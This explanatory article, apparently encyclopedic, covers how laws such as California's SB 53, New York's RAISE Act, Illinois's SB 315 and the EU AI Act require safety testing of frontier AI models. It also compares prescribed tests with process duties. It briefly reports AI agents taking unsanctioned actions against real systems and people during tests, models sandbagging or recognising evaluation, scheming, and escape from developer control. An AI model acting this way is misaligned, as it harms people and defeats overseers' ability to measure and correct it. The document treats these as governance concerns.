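# Safety testing of AI models in law: prescribed tests and documented process

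## What a legal duty to test consists of

AI developers test their models before release, and often during training, to find out whether the models can do dangerous things or tend to behave unsafely. They call a structured test of this kind a model evaluation. Many laws and bills now require this testing, mostly for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

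Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that the Act gives little other guidance on what an evaluation should contain, so providers must define the task themselves, while evaluators still disagree about how to do it. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, each of which would set up a testing regime under a new regulator.

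### Six questions

A legal duty to test can be broken down into six questions. Drafters can answer each one in the law itself or leave it to someone else, and a reader can check which they did in any testing law.

1. Which property does the test measure?
2. Which version of the system does the tester examine?
3. What procedure does the tester follow?
4. What is the pass mark, the result that separates compliance from failure?
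5. Who does the testing?
6. What follows from a failure?

Few people would oppose a duty to ensure that a model does not give material help in making a biological weapon, but this property is hard to measure. What counts as material help depends on whether the user is a novice or a trained virologist, and on how much a search engine or a textbook would already help them.

Tests also differ in whether they measure capability or behaviour. A capability test measures the most that testers can get a model to do, while a behaviour test measures what the model tends to do in a given situation. A model that could talk a novice through every step of a dangerous task, but declines whenever anyone asks, would do badly on a safety test of its capability and well on one of its behaviour.

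Capability tests and behaviour tests can each miss danger. Testers will underestimate a model's capability if they make a weak attempt at elicitation, the work of drawing out its full ability with prompts, tools or further training. Behaviour tests can only sample situations, and the model may act differently in an untested one or recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In practice, capability tests can also produce evidence about behaviour. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs,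 and these events would not have affected the result under a pass mark based only on capability.

The version matters because developers alter a model at several stages. A tester might receive the model straight after its main training, the same model after further training to refuse dangerous requests, or the finished product with filters on its inputs and outputs. Any of these may run inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A reassuring biology result for the filtered product is little evidence that the model is safe without its filters. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues more generally that safety is "not an isolated model property", because many risks depend on the system around the model, who uses it and what they use it for.

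*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) shows how much room the wording of a procedural requirement can leave. The most abstract requirement would have companies use adequate methods to test their systems empirically. A somewhat more specific one would name the types of capability to evaluate and require companies to involve independent third parties and use the results in deployment decisions. The most specific would prescribe a detailed testing regime, which in the weapon example means the tasks, the number of attempts, the harness and the amount of elicitation.

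Setting a pass mark involves several decisions. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a study of the AI Act's accuracy requirement, separates four: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure performance and where to set the threshold. Each involves a value judgement. Before setting the threshold in the weapon case, someone has to choose between scoring a model's answers to laboratory questions and measuring how much further novices get with its help. They also have to decide how many refusals to honest vaccine researchers are acceptable for each refusal to a terrorist. Thresholds for a model's behaviour are even harder to set. According to *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), the science of evaluation is not yet close to identifying a precise threshold for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

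A law may have developers test their own models or bring in outsiders. Hashim and his co-authors report that one of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The other two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess developers or models. A law can also assign different people to run a test and to judge its result.

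The last element is the consequence of a test result, which can be as slight as a note in a file. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes intermediate consequences: if a result is unconvincing, a regulator could require more tests, more safeguards around the deployed model or more training. The most severe consequence is a block on release, which can be limited to narrow conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent to Congress. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department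 of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. Evaluation results are not usually expressed in dollars or casualties, so someone would still have to turn a test score into a forecast of harm to apply this threshold.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample the power to act on their findings.

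### One duty, written four ways

A drafter could write the weapon duty into law in at least four forms. The example wordings here use an invented protocol and percentage.

A prescribed test might read: "Before release, the developer shall run Protocol B on the model with its safeguards switched off, and shall not release a model that scores above 40 per cent." An outcome duty prohibits a result without prescribing a test: "No developer shall release a model that gives material help in making a biological weapon." A process duty, which scholars call management-based regulation, governs how the developer goes about testing: "The developer shall write a plan for testing whether its models give such help, carry out the plan and keep a record of the results." The remaining form makes release depend on an assessor's approval: "The developer shall give the designated assessor access to the model,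 and shall not release it without the assessor's approval."

| | Prescribed test | Outcome duty | Process duty | Appointed assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Score on a named test | Material help | Topic in the law, measure up to the developer | Left to the assessor |
| Version | Model without safeguards | Whatever the developer releases | Developer chooses | Assessor chooses, within the access it gets |
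| Procedure | Protocol B | Developer chooses | Developer chooses and writes it down | Assessor chooses |
| Pass mark | 40 per cent | "Material", as a court or regulator later reads it | Developer's own, or none | Assessor's judgement |
| Tester | Developer | Nobody in particular | Developer | Assessor |
| Consequence | No release | Penalty or liability afterwards | Penalty for a missing plan or record, none for a bad result | No release without approval |

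With the prescribed test, the developer knows as soon as the test is run whether its model complies. But a model that scores 39 per cent complies even if it later helps a terrorist in a way that Protocol B does not test. That model would breach the outcome duty, but this is established only after release, when a court or regulator decides what "material" meant. Before then, the developer has to guess. A duty of care, the general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, is similar to the outcome duty because it too names no test. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted such a duty for AI firms, together with a power to block unsafe models.

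A law that appoints an assessor leaves most of the questions for the assessor to answer. How strict the duty is then depends on whether anyone gives the assessor a standard to apply, and the bills differ on this. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards that the government sets, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. A bill can also combine several forms of duty. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which adds something like an outcome duty to the government's tests. The six questions therefore work best when applied to one provision at a time.

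### Where the content sits

Schuett and colleagues distinguish three levels at which details missing from a statute can be filled in: legislation, which a parliament passes; regulation, which an executive agency issues; and voluntary technical standards, which come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each level adds detail to the one above. A voluntary standard can also acquire legal weight. In the EU, a firm is presumed to comply with a law if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that an officially appointed standards body has developed to support that law. A vague requirement in a statute can therefore become something close to a prescribed test once a standard fills in the detail.

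Below the technical standard is the developer's own document, often called a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that has since been replaced. Under that version, the company would keep its existing safeguards if testing showed that a model was "sufficiently below" the relevant capability thresholds. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. If a law only requires developers to have such a policy and follow it, a model passes when these two company officers judge it to be "sufficiently below" the thresholds.

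Schuett and colleagues argued that the right level for detailed rules depends on who has the expertise, how often the content needs revising, whose incentives fit the public interest, and whether those at higher levels can oversee those at lower levels. For model evaluations, they recommended abstract wording at every level, including technical standards, because developers are best placed to elicit their own models' abilities. They paired this with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and expected the rules to become more specific over time. The Tony Blair Institute paper likewise proposed keeping thresholds, model access and evaluation metrics largely out of primary legislation and delegating them to authorities competent to decide them.

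Toner and Fist, two policy researchers, made an earlier version of the argument in *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023). They thought it was too early to write pre-deployment assessments into law because nobody had agreed on a suite of them. They proposed that developers first report the assessments they were already running, which regulators could later turn into specific requirements. All of these proposals deliberately leave the required tests unspecified until more is known.

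### Rules, standards and what each costs

Legal theorists had studied that choice long before AI. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, draws the line by timing. A rule gets its content before people act; a standard gets its content afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. (The word causes trouble here, because a *technical* standard is closer to a rule in Kaplow's sense: its authors fix the content beforehand.)

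Timing is separate from detail, as Kaplow (2012) restates in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A flat ban on releasing any model above a certain size would be a rule with hardly any detail, while a court applying the words "material help" might work out a long list of factors.

The two also differ in where the costs fall. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person subject to the law has to work out what it demands, and so does each adjudicator. Write *R* and *S* for the cost of creating the rule and the standard, *r* and *s* for the cost of applying each of them once, and *n* for the number of times that people apply the law. The rule is the cheaper of the two when

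*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

Suppose that agreeing on Protocol B costs $10 million more than writing "material help", but saves $500,000 in expert and legal fees each time someone applies the law. The protocol breaks even at the twentieth use. Speed limits easily break even because millions of drivers consult them every day. A protocol for frontier models may well not, because few companies build them and the number of uses, *n*, includes only those before the protocol goes out of date.

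Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires, so conduct tends to follow rules more closely than standards whose content is decided later. When the potential harm is a biological weapon, getting developers to act properly before they release a model could justify the high cost of drafting detailed rules.

A process duty fits awkwardly into Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. A legal authority supplies the content of both, before people act in the case of a rule and afterward in the case of a standard. Under a process duty, the developer supplies the content, and a legal authority might never decide whether it was good enough.

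### When a duty reduces to documentation

That possibility prompts the complaint that a duty to test is really a duty to write things down. A duty to test *reduces to documentation* when the law sets neither the pass mark nor the consequence of failure, so that a complete record satisfies the duty whatever the result. "The law" here includes the statute, binding regulations and standards, and whatever a regulator or court has the power to decide later.

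A hypothetical developer tests its model carefully and finds that it can guide a novice to a working biological weapon. The developer records the result accurately, files the record and releases the model. If the developer has not breached the testing law, the duty to test is only a duty to document.

Some borderline duties still include a pass mark. A vague one such as "unreasonable risk" gives a court something to apply, and a regulator free to block releases can set the pass mark case by case. A duty to follow one's own framework takes its pass mark from the framework, so its strength depends on the limits on rewriting that document. If the developer may amend it just before release, the pass mark is only nominal. Weak enforcement is a separate problem, since the law can prescribe a test even if nobody checks that it is done. Documentation is still useful because it can inform a government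 or serve as evidence in a lawsuit, and Toner and Fist wanted reporting first so that requirements could develop from it.

People who debate these laws take four main positions. Some want binding law to specify the test itself, including its procedure and pass mark. Others want the law to prescribe how developers plan, carry out and record their testing, but leave the choice of tests to the people who know the models best. Sceptics object that these process duties turn into paperwork, which a developer can complete without making any model safer. A fourth group wants the law to require testing by a competent, independent assessor, who would decide which tests to run and what counts as passing.

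## What AI laws in force require developers to test

Legislatures have so far mostly required a documented process rather than prescribed tests. As of October 2026, two laws with testing provisions bind developers of frontier models: California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though SB 315's central duties begin a year later. Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until December 2027.

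The American laws grew out of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He then convened a working group, and SB 53 followed its recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

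New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* in 2025 and replaced it the next year with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois came third with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In Europe, a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds details that Article 55 leaves open.

The table below applies the six questions to each text.

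| Text | Property | Version | Procedure | Pass mark | Tester | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Risk of mass casualties or comparable harm | Model and modified copies | Developer's own, recorded so that others could repeat it | "Unreasonable risk" | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | No release |
| RAISE as passed in 2025 | Risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Model, and what others might turn it into | Developer's own, recorded so that others could repeat it | "Unreasonable risk" | Developer | No release |
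| SB 53, amended RAISE, SB 315 | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Developer chooses | Developer chooses and describes | Developer's own thresholds | Developer; in Illinois, an outside auditor checks compliance | Whatever the developer's framework provides |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks | Not specified | "Standardised protocols", which the Act does not name | None | Provider | Provider must mitigate the risk |
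| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks and any others the provider identifies | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Provider chooses, within minimum conditions | Provider's own risk tiers | Provider and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | No release until the provider judges the risk acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Consistent performance and compliance with the Act's other requirements | System before it goes on the market | Provider chooses | Provider's own, fixed before the test | Provider | Provider must correct the system before selling it |

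None of the laws in the table sets a score that a model must reach to pass a test. The numbers in the laws serve other purposes. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations determines which models the American laws cover, and figures for deaths and dollar amounts determine which harms count.

### What SB 1047 demanded

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol that identified a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

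Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling such harm. It had to record the tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and keep the record for five years after the model went out of use. A separate clause prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

The California Legislature's bill was unusually specific about which version of a model to test. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests dealt with changes that someone might make after training, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning (further training on additional data), access to tools and the removal of safeguards. In the biological weapon example, testing only a finished product that refuses such requests would not have met this requirement.

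"Unreasonable risk" is vague, but the bill listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. One factor was whether the developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models. This would have tied the legal standard to industry practice, so the standard would have risen without amendment as testing improved, but it would have been lenient if the whole industry tested badly.

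SB 1047 therefore combined a process duty with an outcome duty. A developer could have chosen its own tests, but documenting them fully would not have excused releasing a dangerous model. The bill would also have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

### How New York dropped the replication clause

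The New York State Senate's first draft borrowed heavily from SB 1047. It required the protocol to be detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The version that passed in 2025 dropped that clause but kept SB 1047's requirement that test records let third parties replicate the procedure.

An outside team could repeat a test only if the record included the full procedure, with the exact prompts and scoring rules, and identified the model version tested. Such a record would also make it hard for the developer to hide a weak test behind a reassuring summary.

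The New York State Senate's 2025 text gave the attorney general access to the safety protocol on request, but it gave nobody an express right to see the test records or rerun the tests. The records had to be detailed enough for third parties, but the law did not involve any, and unlike SB 1047 it did not provide for an auditor. The duty to test was also indirect, because the New York text required developers to implement a protocol that described a testing procedure, whereas SB 1047 required them to assess their models before release.

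Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53.

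| | RAISE as passed in 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm that counts | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
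| What the developer must describe | Its testing procedure, in detail | How it defines and assesses its own thresholds, in detail |
| Test records | Detailed enough for third parties to replicate the test | No such requirement |
| Test results | No duty to publish | Published summary for each new or substantially modified model |
| Release | Prohibited if it would create an unreasonable risk | No prohibition |

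Lawmakers specified what developers must disclose rather than which tests they must run, although specifying the tests could have met the governor's objection. They also removed the replication clause and the ban on dangerous releases. The public gained some information, since the 2025 version did not require developers to publish results. But readers of a summary can learn only what the developer concluded, and cannot check how it reached that conclusion.

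The change also makes one comparison of the two states' laws out of date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) found SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, more prescriptive than RAISE. That was fair for transparency reports and whistleblower protections, but the 2025 RAISE text required more on testing.

New York could recover some of the lost detail by regulation. The New York State Senate's amended text creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. That power might allow a rule on what test records must contain, but a rule setting a pass mark for release would be much harder to justify, because the power concerns information and the statute no longer restricts release.

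### What the three state laws require

None of the three state laws directly requires developers to test a model. The core section of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If the developer commits to a test in its framework, it must run that test.

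Illinois's law uses almost the same words as California's. New York's law, as written, requires more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic. A framework of a few general principles would be easier to defend under California's law than under New York's.

All three laws also require a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, including models it has not yet released.

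If a developer's model can guide a novice to a working biological weapon, SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text would very probably have prohibited its release. Under the three later laws, whether the release is legal depends on the developer's framework. The release breaks the law if the framework rules out releasing a model with that ability, but if the framework only requires senior staff to review the test result, the developer can release the model after that review.

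The developer has to publish a summary and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could not simply withhold the result. However, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* permits it to redact parts of the summary when necessary to protect public safety or trade secrets, among other things. Instructions for a weapon plainly qualify. A developer might argue that the finding itself does too, since terrorists could learn from it which model to use. It would have to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the same concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

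The developer can also change its framework. Under SB 53 and the New York and Illinois texts, it has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. None of them requires approval, or publication before the change takes effect. A developer could therefore relax a threshold, release the model the next day, and publish its explanation weeks later. Having to explain the change publicly may be embarrassing, which gives the developer some reason to keep the threshold, but not much when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

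The Illinois General Assembly's act defines catastrophic risk to include "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, but not information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. New York and California use the same approach. Testing a model's knowledge of biology cannot settle whether its assistance meets this definition, so testers would have to compare what people achieve with and without the model. The laws imply this comparison but do not require developers to make it.

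The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state a broader expectation that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York copied the sentence into its own law. In both laws it appears among the statements of intent and creates no duty.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond California and New York. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

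Large frontier developers must hire an independent third-party auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

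The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Illinois statute and assess the developer's internal controls. The statute does not require the auditor to test a model or judge the quality of the developer's tests. A developer that promised a weak test and ran it as promised would probably receive a clean report.

SB 1047 had a similar audit clause, but its auditor would have checked compliance with a stricter section, which banned unreasonably risky releases and required replicable test records. Illinois requires the audit but imposes neither of those duties. It does give outsiders a little help by requiring developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

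Starting in 2027, Illinois requires large developers to publish summaries of assessments made under their frameworks, but it does not require the frameworks themselves until 2028. These developers will already have frameworks because California requires them.

### Articles 9 and 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 comes closer to directly requiring tests. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has this status. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. These risks are large-scale harms to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental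 rights.

Article 55's requirements that testing protocols be standardised and that they reflect the state of the art are in tension. A protocol becomes standardised when people agree on it and stop changing it, while the state of the art in testing keeps changing. The Act doesn't appoint anyone to declare what the state of the art is. A harmonised standard could supply the missing protocol, but Article 55 would still lack a pass mark unless the standard also set one.

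In the meantime, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act, or show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Either way, an annex to the Act requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies, including their results, criteria, metrics and limitations. The description is for the regulator, so it can include much more than a public summary would.

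Article 9 covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The provider must test the system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For example, a company selling software to screen job applicants might decide in advance that the software must wrongly reject fewer than 3 per cent of qualified candidates, with 95 per cent confidence. These figures are illustrative, and the company would have to set its own.

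Article 9 requires the provider to choose the metric and threshold before running the test, so the provider cannot see a disappointing result and then decide it was good enough. None of the American laws contains such a rule. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but in most of the listed uses the provider makes that judgement and assesses its own compliance.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

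### The Code of Practice, step by step

The most detailed official text on testing frontier models is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It sets out a process duty with unusually demanding conditions.

Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. During development, it can run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training, but it must complete the full assessment before release.

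For that assessment, the signatory must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code gives examples, from question sets to experiments that measure how much a model helps human participants, and lets the signatory choose. It also requires some open-ended testing, where testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, which may reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

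An appendix then sets three conditions for rigorous evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A biology test would lack internal validity if a software fault cut off the model's answers and lowered its score, and external validity if the score bore little relation to how much the model would help a novice in a real laboratory. It would not be reproducible if another team with the same data, code and conditions got a different result. The reproducibility condition resembles the clause that New York dropped, but it does not give outside researchers a right to the materials needed to repeat the test.

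The Code requires testers to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the malicious actors in the relevant scenario could, and to at least match the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. If the scenario involves a well-funded group that can fine-tune a model, the testers have to fine-tune it too. However, the signatory writes the scenario, so it can lower the standard by assuming a less capable attacker. Testers must also try to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

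If a signatory relies on safeguards when deciding to release a model, it must also test those safeguards, including under attack. For example, a company cannot show that its biology filter works by testing it only with questions that do not try to get around it.

The Code is most concrete about people and resources:

- **Staff.** Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Indicative qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method for the risk, or three years of applied work in a relevant field.
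- **Access.** Where appropriate, testers get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning that it writes before answering) and technical data about its internal workings.
- **Time.** The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods.
- **Other resources.** Testers need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is.

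Even here, the words "indicative", "appropriate" and "example" give signatories some discretion. A signatory that allowed 12 days would not automatically breach the Code, but it would have to explain why 12 were adequate. Twenty business days is a substantial commitment for companies that release new models every few months.

Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and give them adequate access, information and time. A signatory does not need independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the search, the Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days.

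Under the Code, each signatory sets its own standard for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It explains which tiers are acceptable and adds a safety margin. It may proceed with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

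The signatory must defend this decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to verify a score, but they could reveal that a test had absurd questions or that the model refused to answer. The signatory must also send the office any update to its framework within five business days of confirming it, whereas the American laws allow 30 days.

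The Code's original signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains all of these testing provisions. Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still applies to any Meta model above the systemic-risk threshold, but a provider outside the Code has to persuade the Commission that its own way of complying is adequate.

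## The case for writing the test into law

No law in force on frontier models sets a pass mark, which supporters of prescribed tests consider the most important part of such a law. They want everyone to know in advance which test result will keep a model off the market.

### What a fixed test would offer

A test written into law gives developers fair notice. A model fails Protocol B, the invented biology test, if it scores above 40 per cent. A developer can run the test before release and know whether its model complies, without waiting for a court to interpret "unreasonable risk".

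Giving every company the same test also treats competitors alike. California's SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, so the company that promises the most faces the strictest requirements. With a single pass mark, no company can gain an advantage by writing a vaguer framework.

If the law prescribed the test, regulators, customers and insurers could compare results across companies and over time. At present, two developers can each report that a model passed its biology evaluation even if the two evaluations had nothing in common. Courts would also have an easier job, because a judge applying Protocol B would need to know whether the developer ran the test properly and what the score was, rather than hear experts disagree for days about whether a risk was unreasonable. If the two sides disputed the score, they could run the test again.

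A legislature, or an agency that answers to one, also has more right than an AI company to decide how much help with a weapon is too much. No measurement settles that question, and the American framework laws leave it to the company that profits from releasing the model.

Few proposals set out a complete test of this kind for frontier models, because evaluators have not agreed on one. The SAFE AI Act, with its government safety standards, comes fairly close. Chinese regulators have gone further for chatbots and other generative services. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654, says in its introduction that it is "urgently necessary to establish safety baselines through standards and specifications" because generative AI has brought many new security risks.

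### The crash dummy's neck

American car regulators have had to write precise tests since 1966, when Congress required vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted the last phrase in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

The case concerned Standard 208, which would have required every new car, by August 1975, to protect its occupants without anyone fastening a seat belt. Manufacturers said that only airbags could do this. In the main test, a car carrying dummies hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, and instruments in the dummies measured the impact on the head and chest. The car passed if the readings stayed within set limits.

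Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers challenged the specification for the test dummy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had adopted it from an engineering society, whose own subcommittee thought it should serve only as a guide because it had been written for research. A compliant dummy's neck could be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which affected the forces on the head. The chest specification was so loose that two compliant dummies could give widely different readings, and the head specification was loose too. The same car might therefore pass with one dummy and fail with another.

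The judges held that an objective test has to meet three conditions. It must give identical results under exactly the same conditions. A rational procedure must be able to show decisively whether the product complies. And compliance must depend on readings from instruments, not on "the subjective opinions of human beings".

NHTSA replied that the dummy was the best available and that better specifications would follow. It also promised not to penalise a manufacturer whose own tests showed compliance if the dummies had caused the agency's different result. The Sixth Circuit called this promise "illusory", because officials would still have to judge whether the manufacturer had tested properly and what had caused the difference. The court struck out the dummy requirement and ordered the agency to delay the airbag rule until a reasonable time after it had issued an adequate specification.

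The court was willing to let the agency demand technology that did not yet exist, but it thought manufacturers could not be made to invent a safety device and the instrument for measuring it at the same time. The ruling interprets one car statute and does not bind anyone who writes AI law. Still, Article 55 of the AI Act and the state framework laws leave developers with roughly the task the court thought unfair, since they have to build the model and also work out how to measure its safety.

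Judge Miller dissented on this point. He feared that the ruling would "postpone indefinitely" a device likely to save many lives, and he thought "objective" should simply mean "measurable". One part of Standard 208 required the dummies to stay inside the car as it rolled over. Anybody can check that by looking, but the majority's definition seemed to rule out a test without instruments. The same definition would be a problem for many AI evaluations, since people often grade the answers. Miller also thought the industry could improve the test while it improved the airbag.

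NHTSA fixed the defect quickly. Rhule, in a later paper on crash dummies, recounts that the agency developed new specifications and in 1973 created a separate part of the federal regulations to hold them. This supports the case for prescribed tests, because the agency could fix the defect by specifying a physical object more closely. A frontier model test has more parts that can vary, such as the prompts and the harness. Each can change the score, as the dummy's neck changed the readings, so Protocol B would have to specify them all.

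Even a perfectly repeatable test may measure the wrong thing. The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy was a poor guide to what happens to people in a crash, but the court did not need to decide that. In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to improve protection for people of different sizes and to reduce the injuries and deaths that airbags caused, including among infants and children. NHTSA's resulting rule added dummies of other sizes to the existing one, which represented an average-sized man. A test that used only that dummy could not show what an airbag would do to a child, however precisely engineers specified the dummy.

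In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss numerical limits on risk itself, such as how far a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider these more principled than limits on capability, because risk limits specify directly how much risk is too much, and they think regulators should ultimately set them. But they also consider risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a model is released. For now, they would have companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits.

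The *Chrysler* case shows why a risk threshold is not a prescribed test. Standard 208 had numerical limits but failed because it lacked a reliable measuring instrument. A law that capped the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack at one in a million would set an exact pass mark, but two competent assessors could produce estimates a thousand times apart, and a court would have no test to rerun.

### From assurance levels to protection profiles

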